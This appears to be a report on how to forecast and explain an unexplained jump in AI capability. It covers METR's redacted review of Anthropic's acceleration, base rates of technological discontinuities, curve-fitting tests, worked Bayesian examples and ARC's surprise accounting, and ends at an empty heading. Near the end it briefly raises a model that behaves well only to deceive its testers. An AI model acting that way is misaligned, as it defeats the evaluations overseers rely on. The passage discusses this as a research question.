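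Some sceptics doubt that the benchmarks represent research ability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does much worse on real work inside companies than benchmark trends suggest. He finds in OpenAI's data that the length of real research tasks its systems could do grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. This is evidence against assuming that 1.9 times as much benchmark growth means 1.9 times as much research progress. But Naam could make little use of data from Anthropic, because the company had not released comparable figures. METR restricted its judgment to well-specified tasks, and listed the AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers as another reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. It also noted that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world, so the estimate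 could be too high or too low.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

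Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive. He added that other companies could use them as a roadmap, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

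This argument has some merit, because a good enough explanation of faster progress is also a set of instructions for making progress faster. But secrecy means that readers have to trust METR on the points in dispute, including the finding on compute and the share of the acceleration due to AI. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Anthropic also had an unusually strong commercial interest in secrecy, since it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

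Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. METR's view of what might hold back further progress had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The people with the best access could say with some confidence that progress had sped up, but they were still guessing how much of the speedup was due to AI. Whether an explanation is missing because evidence is withheld or because nobody knows the answer matters when deciding whether to stop looking for one.

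thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions, and passed on a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the company. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to pin down. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The concerns about commercial secrets and roadmaps apply to that analysis as much as to METR's, so it may well leave out the same details.

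## How a forecaster should treat an unexplained jump

People who plan around AI progress can't wait for Anthropic to publish the causes of its acceleration. A team that builds safety tests, for example, needs to estimate now how capable models will be in a year. When nobody can explain why a model's capabilities jumped, the usual starting point is the base rate, or how often technologies have improved suddenly in the past.

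### How often technologies jump

In 2018, AI Impacts applied the results of its unfinished search of the history of technology to AI. It had verified around five advances that each equaled more than about ten years of earlier progress, and it knew of several other likely cases. Such jumps seemed rare on any measure that people had cared about and tried to improve.

AI Impacts then considered reasons why AI might be an exception. One is that humans achieve far more than other apes, although little evolutionary time separates them, so a modest increase in computing hardware might bring a huge gain. AI Impacts replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans are now good at, and that if extra hardware helped that much, developers would already be using a great deal of it.

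Discontinuities are rare even though people have invented many simple things, so there is little reason to expect one just because intelligence might depend on one simple idea that gives whoever finds it everything at once. Developers will also be able to run huge numbers of copies of the first human-level system, as they can with any software. This rarely causes a discontinuity because each copy usually replaces something only slightly worse, as when a new audio player replaces an old one.

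According to AI Impacts, a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI could look like a discontinuity but wouldn't strictly be one, because each step would be only slightly faster than the one before. AI Impacts wasn't persuaded by the feedback loop argument, because such loops are common and very rarely come to dominate, but it said it could change its mind if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is relevant, but it isn't such a model.

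AI Impacts concluded that none of the arguments it had seen justified expecting a large discontinuity in AI, though it called the question open.

This base rate is of little use for judging a jump like Mythos Preview's, which was worth months of progress rather than ten years. Even the 2007 chess program that AI Impacts uses to illustrate a discontinuity was only about five years ahead of the trend. Jumps of a few months may be common in every technology, but nobody has counted them. We also can't calculate a rate from five cases without knowing how many trends the researchers searched and over how many years. After a small jump, forecasters can learn more from how often a new AI model has beaten its trend by that much, and where the next few models fell relative to the trend.

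### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

In 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated with several colleagues whether AI would advance gradually or in leaps. They disagreed partly about whether the history of other technologies is good evidence.

Christiano relied on the observations that important achievements generally take a lot of work, and that the larger the rewards, the more people are already doing that work. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and an industry grew around it in the meantime. By the time a technology is important, many people have looked for easy improvements, so a small idea with a huge effect is unlikely to remain undiscovered. This helps explain the low base rate of sudden jumps, and it should also apply to AI, which is now a very large industry.

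Yudkowsky agreed that progress often takes a lot of work but thought Christiano's conclusion needed further premises, including that several groups will spend billions before anyone succeeds and that this spending will bring much of the benefit early because there are no large thresholds. He said that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough and that there isn't always an earlier system that can do many of the same things.

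Rob Bensinger made a similar argument. He imagined someone in 1800 who learns that new physics will make possible a bomb that can destroy a city. That person should estimate the bomb's power from the physics, since the history of ships and buildings is almost irrelevant. Similarly, a customer in a bookshop doesn't worry that most shops don't sell books. Yudkowsky endorsed both comparisons.

Rohin Shah defended using base rates. If one technology in 20 had made a sudden jump, he would start with a 5% chance that the next one would, and change that estimate when he learned something specific about it, such as that it used entirely new physics. He didn't know of anything comparable about AI. Bensinger thought human intelligence was the relevant fact, since it had already transformed the world once.

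Shah's procedure suits an unexplained jump. Bensinger is right that detailed knowledge of a mechanism can make the base rate irrelevant, but we lack that knowledge when a jump is unexplained.

Christiano's argument also limits how far one company can leap ahead, but not how fast the whole industry can move, so someone who expects gradual progress can still expect it to be very fast. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself. He saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Mother Jones notes that most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

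### Testing for a break in the trend

A forecaster can also test whether the trend itself has changed. But a flexible curve will usually fit past scores better than a straight line, even if nothing has changed. So when Epoch AI studied whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it judged each curve by how well it predicted scores that hadn't been used to fit it.

1. Epoch AI fitted each of its eight kinds of curve to the scores up to a cutoff date, which for the ECI was initially June 2024.
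2. It used each curve to predict later scores and measured the typical error, √(average of (predicted − actual)²). It had decided in advance to rely mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.
3. It added the next observation to the data and repeated the procedure until the data ran out.
4. It ranked the curves by their average error, then left out observations to see whether the ranking changed. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best.

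The slowest of the eight curves was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. The others included a line with one bend, a quadratic and an exponential.

Epoch AI also reached the same main conclusions with four ways of preparing the data: using only record-setting models, using only the main numbered releases from three companies, taking the best score available on each day, and drawing straight lines between the records. The last method matters because a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster.

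The separate lines for older and reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

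The winning pair of lines includes a possible cause of the jump, since one line is for reasoning models and the other is for the rest. A forecaster knows which line to use on the day a model comes out, whereas a curve based only on dates can't reflect the change until it appears in the scores. So even a rough explanation seems to have improved the predictions. But Epoch AI chose this division after reasoning models had done well, which gave the pair an advantage. Reasoning models also arrived with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

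This kind of test needs several models from after the break, because one new score could fit either a step change or a slope change. A second model helps only if the errors are small, and they may not be. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction equals more than a month of progress. The larger reductions for recent models also made the trend less steep.

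### A forecast that progress would level off

The same data can support very different forecasts. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. METR had concluded that the horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, grows exponentially. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve instead:

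horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Such a curve is steepest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling γ. They dated this point to 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing when they wrote.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison isn't fair, as they acknowledge. They fitted their curve to minimize this error, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. They also measured the error on the same data they used for fitting, which Epoch AI's method avoids.

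Their second model multiplies two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" and "reasoning" ability each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, a new technology takes over as an old one levels off, so the product of their S-curves can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified version with any number of S-curves, whose product levels off only after the last one has passed its inflection point.

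On a logarithmic scale, however, the slope of that simplified product can only fall, because each factor contributes less growth as it levels off. The slope of METR's time horizons rose in 2024. Explaining that rise requires adding a new factor, as Ge and colleagues did with reasoning.

Their two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

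The single S-curve has clearly failed. It implied that horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 level. OpenAI released Astra 15 months later, and with a doubling every four months, horizons would have grown more than tenfold by then. The two-part curve looks wrong too. Until July it was close to an exponential that doubles only every seven months, and actual progress has been much faster. The evidence against it is less clear, because METR has since added much longer tasks and had to estimate how long people would take to do them. Also, less than five months have passed since the two-part curve was meant to separate from the exponential.

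Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and didn't claim that their own was rigorous. They wrote that progress would level off unless there was another breakthrough. But no data could contradict this if researchers can count any new source of progress as a breakthrough afterwards, so researchers would have to say in advance what qualifies. A forecaster could still use the model to treat an unexplained jump as the possible start of another S-curve whose height nobody knows yet.

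Time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The essay *METR time horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending and its share can't keep multiplying. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. The forecast may still turn out wrong, but unlike a simple extension of the curve, it gives a reason for the fast growth to end.

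### A worked forecast

The following example is illustrative, and its weights are invented. A new model scores 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, as Mythos Preview did, so it is 5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months, ahead. Nobody knows why. A forecaster considers three ways in which progress might continue:

| Continuation | Weight | Points above the old line after one year | Months to reach the two-year mark |
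|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement fluke | 0.3 | 0 | 24 |
| Step change | 0.4 | 5.8 | 19 |
| The same step, then twice the old slope | 0.3 | 19.4 | 9 |

The two-year mark is the score that the old trend would reach in two years. In the third row, the model keeps its lead of 5.8 points and adds another 13.6 over the year. The average is

0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 5.8 + 0.3 × 19.4 = 8.1 points above the old line

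The fluke gets substantial weight because a result can depend on the choice of benchmarks. Todd reports that when outsiders converted the model's score to Epoch AI's public scale, it was roughly on trend. AI Impacts' rule of thumb, to keep the old rate after one surprise, puts all the weight on the second row. That may be the best single guess, but it ignores the continuation that matters most to anyone who needs time to prepare.

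The average can also mislead, because none of the three continuations leads to 8.1 points. If a team must have a safeguard ready before models reach the two-year mark, it has between 17 and 18 months on average. A team that planned on that average would have a 30% chance of being about eight months late.

A forecaster can act on an unexplained jump by assigning probabilities to what might happen next and planning for all the likely outcomes. An explanation can improve this forecast but isn't necessary.

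### What an explanation adds

Todd listed four possible causes of the Mythos jump and what each would imply. A fluke would hardly change the expected trend. An unusually large increase in training compute would bring future progress forward, but the company couldn't keep making such increases. If AI was learning general skills for long tasks, or was making researchers much more productive, the acceleration should continue. Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times larger.

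Suppose the forecaster gets good evidence that the developer used an unusual amount of compute. They judge that such evidence would turn up with a probability of 0.1 if the jump was a fluke, 0.6 if it was a step change and 0.2 if the slope had doubled. By Bayes' rule, they multiply each weight by the matching probability and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

0.3 × 0.1 : 0.4 × 0.6 : 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03 : 0.24 : 0.06

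The new weights are about 0.09, 0.73 and 0.18. The average barely changes, from 8.1 to 7.7 points, but the chance of a doubled slope falls from 30% to 18%. If the evidence had instead shown that AI was greatly speeding up research, and the probabilities of that evidence under the three hypotheses were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the weights would be 0.10, 0.28 and 0.62 and the average would rise to 13.6 points.

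We can calculate the value of an explanation if we know what decision depends on the forecast. Suppose a team loses 3 units if it prepares early and 8 units if a doubled slope catches it unprepared. Without an explanation, the team gives the doubled slope a weight of 0.3, so its average loss from waiting is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 units. This is less than 3, so the team waits. If it could learn for certain which continuation was coming, it would prepare only for the doubled slope, with an average loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units. A perfect explanation is therefore worth 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5 units to this team. An explanation that leaves the weights unchanged is worth nothing to the team, even if it is good science.

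The continuations also become easier to tell apart over time. After three months, a step change and a doubled slope differ by only 3.4 points, which is close to the typical error if scores have a standard deviation of 3. After six months, they differ by 6.8 points. If the best model is then 11 points above the old line, the original weights become less than 0.01 for a fluke, 0.25 for a step change and 0.74 for a doubled slope, even without an explanation. An explanation is most valuable in the first few months, before there are enough new scores to tell the continuations apart.

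If the forecaster learned that the jump was a brute fact, with no explanation, that would rule out a fluke, because a measurement error would explain the score. But the odds between a step change and a doubled slope would stay at 4 to 3, because either could be brute. The forecaster also couldn't tell from this whether the jump would last, since a fact with no explanation can still last forever, as the fundamental laws of physics may.

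When a jump is unexplained, forecasters learn that researchers looked for a particular cause and didn't find it, which can be useful. For example, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so any forecast that depends on that cause is less likely to come true.

### Naam's objection

A good forecast of benchmark scores may still be a poor forecast of what AI can do at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, or 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

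Naam bases the benchmark estimates on a rule of thumb that five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. The resulting estimates are roughly nine hours (33 times OpenAI's figure) and six hours (41 times Google's).

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, gives reasons to expect such a gap. A program can score METR's original tasks, which leaves little room for judgment. The tasks don't involve other AI agents, and few limit resources or punish mistakes severely. METR's November update includes tasks that need more judgment, and models did badly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Epoch AI likewise warns that the three measures on which it found an acceleration mostly cover programming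 and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who may be new to the problem, and Naam notes that an expert could be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* argues that time horizons can differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of task, so short horizons on some real work are unsurprising.

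A constant gap would also delay progress without slowing it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 20 months if capabilities double every four months. *The most important graph in AI*, which Todd wrote before Naam's essay, reports that AI did worse on the tasks METR rated as messier but improved on them at a similar rate. However, none of those tasks was as messy as original research.

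Naam accepts that exponential growth soon closes a constant gap. His main claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose so slowly between June and October. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports large gains on longer tasks. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

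Both trends can be present in the same data. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls steadily with each doubling of a task's length. If we assume the same here, OpenAI's four percentages give these rough estimates:

| Chance of success | Task length in March | Task length in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2¼ hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% row extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, so it is only a rough guide. But it shows how the task length agents complete half the time could more than double while the length they complete reliably hardly changed. A researcher who checks the results and tries again can benefit a great deal from the first kind of improvement, but someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to complete longer tasks reliably. Naam's objection is therefore much stronger against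 forecasts of fully automated research than against forecasts of faster research by people with AI assistants.

These data have two limits. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they handed over harder ones, the success rates understate the progress. The same article says that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for frontier models since late 2024. So OpenAI hasn't seen anything close to Anthropic's doubled slope, even on benchmarks, and its data can't show whether such a doubling would carry over to real work.

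A forecaster who cares about research ability rather than scores must also estimate the chance that faster improvement in scores carries over to real research. In the worked example, the probability that the slope has doubled is 0.3. If there is an even chance that the doubling carries over, the probability that research ability is also improving twice as fast is 0.15. Companies could make that chance easier to estimate by testing each new model on the same fixed set of past research tasks, so that changes in what staff delegate couldn't hide or exaggerate its progress.

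## Criteria for deciding where explanation ends

Forecasters can plan around an unexplained jump, but researchers looking for its cause have to decide when to stop. A stopping criterion is a test for making that decision, and most views about jumps suggest one. People who accept the principle of sufficient reason think there is always more to find, but their time and money are limited, so they need a practical test too.

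### Five tests

The measurement test ends the search for an explanation if the jump disappears under fair measures. The test fails if the researcher chose the metric only because it gives a smooth curve, or if nobody cares about the quantity that changes smoothly.

Under the manipulation test, researchers stop searching when they find a cause they can change, and changing it produces or removes the jump. Philosophers of science call this kind of account a mechanistic explanation. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), such an explanation identifies the parts of a mechanism, what they do and how they are organised, which gives people ways to control the result. A trend line may predict a score very well without giving anyone a way to change it.

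Some manipulations are too crude to explain anything. For example, cutting the power to a computer removes every ability a model has, and copying the later model's finished answer into the earlier model makes the earlier model answer correctly. The manipulation should therefore be small and also work on problems the researchers didn't use to find it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly judges explanations by how much they compress what they explain and whether the understanding they give generalises.

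Once an explanation accounts for most of a jump, the spread test compares the remainder with the variation between repeated runs. If a new training method explains all but 2 points of a gain, and scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3, the remaining 2 points don't need a cause of their own. But a few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If five runs have a standard deviation of 3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 8.6. A wide spread can also hide a real cause, such as a feature of the starting weights that nobody has looked for.

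Under the compression test, researchers stop looking for an explanation of a jump if they can't find an account of it that is shorter than the computation that produced it. They then treat the jump as a brute fact, meaning one that has no further explanation. The test gives the wrong result if a short account exists and they looked in the wrong place.

Under the decision test, the search for an explanation ends when explaining further wouldn't change any forecast or decision. This depends on whose decisions we count, and people may later face decisions that nobody has thought of yet.

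The measurement test comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, the manipulation test from philosophy of science and interpretability research, and the compression test from Chaitin and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Statisticians routinely compare effects with the spread of repeated measurements, and decision theorists have long calculated what information is worth. This report proposes using these two ideas to decide when to stop explaining a capability jump, and it also proposes the list of five criteria.

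### Surprise accounting

To apply the compression test, we need to measure how much an explanation explains. In June 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed doing this in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads is one bit and ten heads in a row are ten bits. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left given the explanation

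An explanation's surprise is roughly the number of things that had to turn out right for it to work. Measuring surprise this way prevents researchers from explaining a result by adding assumptions until everything fits.

Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions and gets them all right. Someone who expected it to guess would give this a probability of 1 in 2^100, which is 100 bits of surprise. Researchers then work out a method that the model seems to use, and confirm it by checking 30 features of the network. Each feature had an even chance of matching the method, so the explanation itself has 30 bits of surprise. If the model uses this method, each answer has a 96.6% chance of being right, and the chance of 100 right answers is about 1 in 32, which leaves 5 bits of surprise in the answers.

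| Explanation | Cost in bits | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A stored list of the 100 right answers | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The method | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| The method, with 10 bits of extra detail | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The list explains every answer, but it takes as many bits to state as it removes in surprise. The extra detail removes the last 5 bits of surprise but takes 10 bits to state, so the researchers should leave it out. They may stop once no addition or change would lower the total of the explanation's length and the remaining surprise. Usually nobody can prove that they have reached this point, since someone may still think of a 20-bit explanation. If the model had memorised the answers and no other explanation had a lower total, ARC would accept the list as good enough.

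ARC's own example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, this result carries 256 bits of surprise. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This fact takes one bit to describe and lowers the total to 107.25. A pattern in how the NOT gates in the top half correspond to those in the bottom half takes another 15 bits to describe and removes almost exactly that much surprise, for a total of 107.17. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. The bottom half therefore always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of the two must be TRUE. This last pattern takes 7 bits to describe and removes all the remaining surprise, which brings the total to 23 bits.

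Someone who stopped when progress stalled would have given up at 107 bits, one step before the real explanation. The pattern of NOT gates looked almost worthless on its own, but the final step depended on it. A long stall is therefore weak evidence that a search has reached its end.

ARC could stop at 23 bits because it had built the circuit and knew the design contained no further pattern. For other cases, it suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the result. An engineer who tries 1,024 random designs and keeps the best, for example, has applied ten bits of optimisation. When the two amounts match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

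ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, uses this comparison to define full understanding and tries it on very small trained networks. One network has ten parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. ARC's explanation of this network used about 40 bits: 14 to check the signs and rough sizes of parameters, 4 to compare pairs of coefficients, and 22 to confirm that two further pairs were equal to within about one part in 2,000. Training plausibly needed about this much optimisation, so ARC's researchers were fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood.

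This comparison is much less useful for a large model, because nobody knows how much of the training went into any one ability. ARC notes that the number of bits in a model's weights is an upper limit on the optimisation that selected it. For a model with 13 billion parameters of 16 bits each, this limit is about 200 billion bits. The 100 correct answers amount to only 100 bits of surprise, so anyone using this limit could stop before explaining anything.

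The number of bits assigned to an explanation is also partly arbitrary. In the discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a reader asked why noticing the OR gate counts for only one bit. The reply was that the calculation assumes every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, the same observation would count for four bits. ARC acknowledged that it had not solved this problem. In the example of the 100 questions, one researcher might assign 30 bits to the method and another 40. Both would agree that it explains most of the result, but they might disagree about whether the last few bits are worth pursuing.

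Another reader compared surprise accounting to minimum description length, a method that selects the model giving the shortest description of some data. For the 256 outputs of TRUE, that method would choose a circuit that ignores its input and always outputs TRUE. This describes the outputs well but doesn't explain why the circuit we have produces them. The compression test can mislead in the same way when applied to a jump, because a short formula that fits the scores may have nothing to do with how the model works.

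### Why nobody can certify a brute fact

A jump is brute by the compression test if there is no short account of it. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can establish this. Chaitin's measure K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints a string x, is uncomputable, which means that no program can work it out for every string. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) gives a short proof:

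1. Suppose that some program could compute K(x) for any string.
2. Use it to write a second program, which goes through all strings in order and prints the first one it finds with K greater than some number n.
3. The second program consists of a fixed part of c bits and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. Its length is therefore about c + log₂ n.
4. When n is large enough, c + log₂ n is smaller than n. The program then prints a string that, by its own calculation, no program this short can print.
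5. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K.

For example, suppose the fixed part is a million bits long and n is two million. Writing n takes only 21 bits, so a program of about 1,000,021 bits would print a string that needs more than two million bits.

We can still approach K from above. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes how to run every program up to roughly the string's length for a limited number of steps and record the length of the shortest one that prints the string. As we allow more steps, the recorded length never rises, and it eventually reaches K. But we generally can't tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print the string.

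Researchers who find a shorter account of a jump have shown that the jump is at least that compressible, but a year of searching without finding one doesn't show that none exists. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about strings. We can exhibit a short description of a string, but we can't in general certify that it is the shortest.

We can't always fill the gap with a proof, either. Chaitin calls a program elegant if no smaller program has the same output, and he states in *From Philosophy to Program Size* that proving an N-bit program elegant takes a theory of at least about N bits. With any one set of axioms, mathematicians can therefore prove only finitely many strings incompressible, even though nearly all strings are. We can be almost certain that a string made by tossing a fair coin a million times has no description much shorter than itself. That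 confidence comes from knowing how the string was made, just as ARC's confidence about its circuit did. A table of the sizes at which abilities appear doesn't come from coin tosses, so we can't argue this way about jumps.

These theorems don't cover the more careful definition of bruteness, which limits the time an account takes to use as well as its length. With fixed limits on both, bruteness is computable, because someone could in principle try every program. However, if the table of thresholds takes 1,000 bits and we want an account of under 500 bits, there are about 10^150 programs, far too many to try in practice.

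Past experience is another reason to be cautious about calling a jump brute. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano argues that people have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of a computational experiment. His examples include simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of the table and search programs that work far more often than expected. By understanding, he means an analysis of how the system works that approximately agrees with the results, not an explanation of every detail. There is probably some selection in this record, since people remember the puzzles they solved, but the long run of successes is still evidence that a jump can be explained.

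Researchers can therefore call a jump "brute" only provisionally. When they do, they should report what they searched, with what tools and for how long, so that others know what is left to try.

### Wittgenstein's remark

Near the start of his *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that "Explanations come to an end somewhere" (quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, Hauptli 2014). He was writing about practice, though people sometimes use the remark to support the idea of brute facts. In his example, a shopkeeper receives a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper finds the drawer of apples, looks up "red" on a colour chart, and counts to five as he takes out the apples. Wittgenstein considers how the shopkeeper knows what to do with the word "five", and answers that the shopkeeper simply acts this way.

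In a later passage, which Nickles (2021) quotes in *Bedrock Rules*, Wittgenstein asks how someone is able to follow a rule. He sets aside causes and considers only how the person can justify what they do. Once the justifications run out, he writes, "I have reached bedrock, and my spade is turned." *The Chain of Reasons* discusses why he thought chains of reasons must end while chains of causes need not.

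Someone marking an arithmetic test may be asked how they know that 100 plus 278 is 378. They can go through the addition column by column, and may finally have to say that this is what adding means. They can't justify it any further and don't need to. But this doesn't help explain why one model adds correctly and a smaller one doesn't, which is a question about causes. A researcher who answers that question with "explanations end somewhere" is making an excuse.

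### What further explanation is worth

The decision test has a standard mathematical form:

value of further information = expected loss if we decide now − expected loss if we find out first

For a particular decision, the search is worth continuing only while this value exceeds the cost of the search. The team in the earlier example loses 3 units if it prepares early and 8 if it is unprepared for a doubled rate of progress, which has a probability of 0.3. If it waits, it loses 2.4 units on average. If it knew for certain whether the rate had doubled, it would prepare only in that case and lose 0.9 units on average, so certainty is worth 1.5 units.

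Real investigations give less certain answers. Suppose the team can pay for a study that correctly identifies whether progress has doubled 80% of the time. With probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, the study will report a doubling. The chance that there really is one then rises to 63%, and the team should prepare, at a loss of 3. With probability 0.62, the study will report no doubling. The chance of one falls to about 10%, and the team should wait, at an average loss of 0.77. The overall average is

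0.38 × 3 + 0.62 × 0.77 ≈ 1.62

The study is therefore worth 2.4 − 1.62 = 0.78 units. If it costs 1 unit, the team should stop there, even if the jump has a good explanation that someone else could find. A regulator with more at stake could reasonably decide to pay for the study based on the same evidence.

This calculation includes only the decisions the team already knows about. Research into how small models learn to copy strings changes hardly anyone's plans today, but its methods could later help explain a very important jump. The decision test is therefore better for deciding what to fund this year than for closing a question permanently.

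### True and false ends

The search for an explanation can stop for reasons unrelated to the jump. A company may withhold the data, as Anthropic did when it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Money may run out, as it would for anyone who tried to retrain PaLM many times to learn why its 62-billion-parameter version succeeded. People may also lose interest, and few research groups would now pay to study the arithmetic of a model from 2020 further.

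One way to recognise a false end is to ask whether a researcher would resume the search if they had what was missing, such as the raw data or a bigger budget. If so, they have only run into an obstacle. The end is true if they would have no question left to investigate even with everything they could use, though it may be an end only for that particular question.

A lack of tools is harder to recognise, because a jump we lack the tools to explain looks very much like a brute one, which has no explanation. Christiano gives the example of testing GPT-5.6 on random mathematics problems. Researchers can measure its success rate but cannot derive it by analysing the network. He thinks an explanation very probably exists, but he puts the chance that finding explanations is not too much harder than producing the behaviour by training at less than 50%. If explanations exist but are too much harder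 to find, some jumps will have explanations that nobody can find in practice.

Other explanations end where the question becomes one for a different field. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives the example of a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". Matolcsi points out that a full explanation would include the 2008 election and eventually all of history, but none of that is inside the network. A researcher who studies the network can take it as given that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the training text. The machine learning explanation ends there, and a historian can explain why the text has that pattern.

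Matolcsi worried that people could misuse this exemption. If "Obama" after "Barack" needs no explanation, someone might say the same of a model that always behaves well when asked to, even though it could be doing so only to deceive its testers. Christiano replied in 2026 that researchers should take only simple facts about the data as given, whereas "this model behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself. He also said that ARC no longer accepts any brute facts about purely computational systems. On this view, researchers explaining a jump in arithmetic can take as given that the training text contains sums, but not the size at which the jump occurs.

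### Stopping too early and stopping too late

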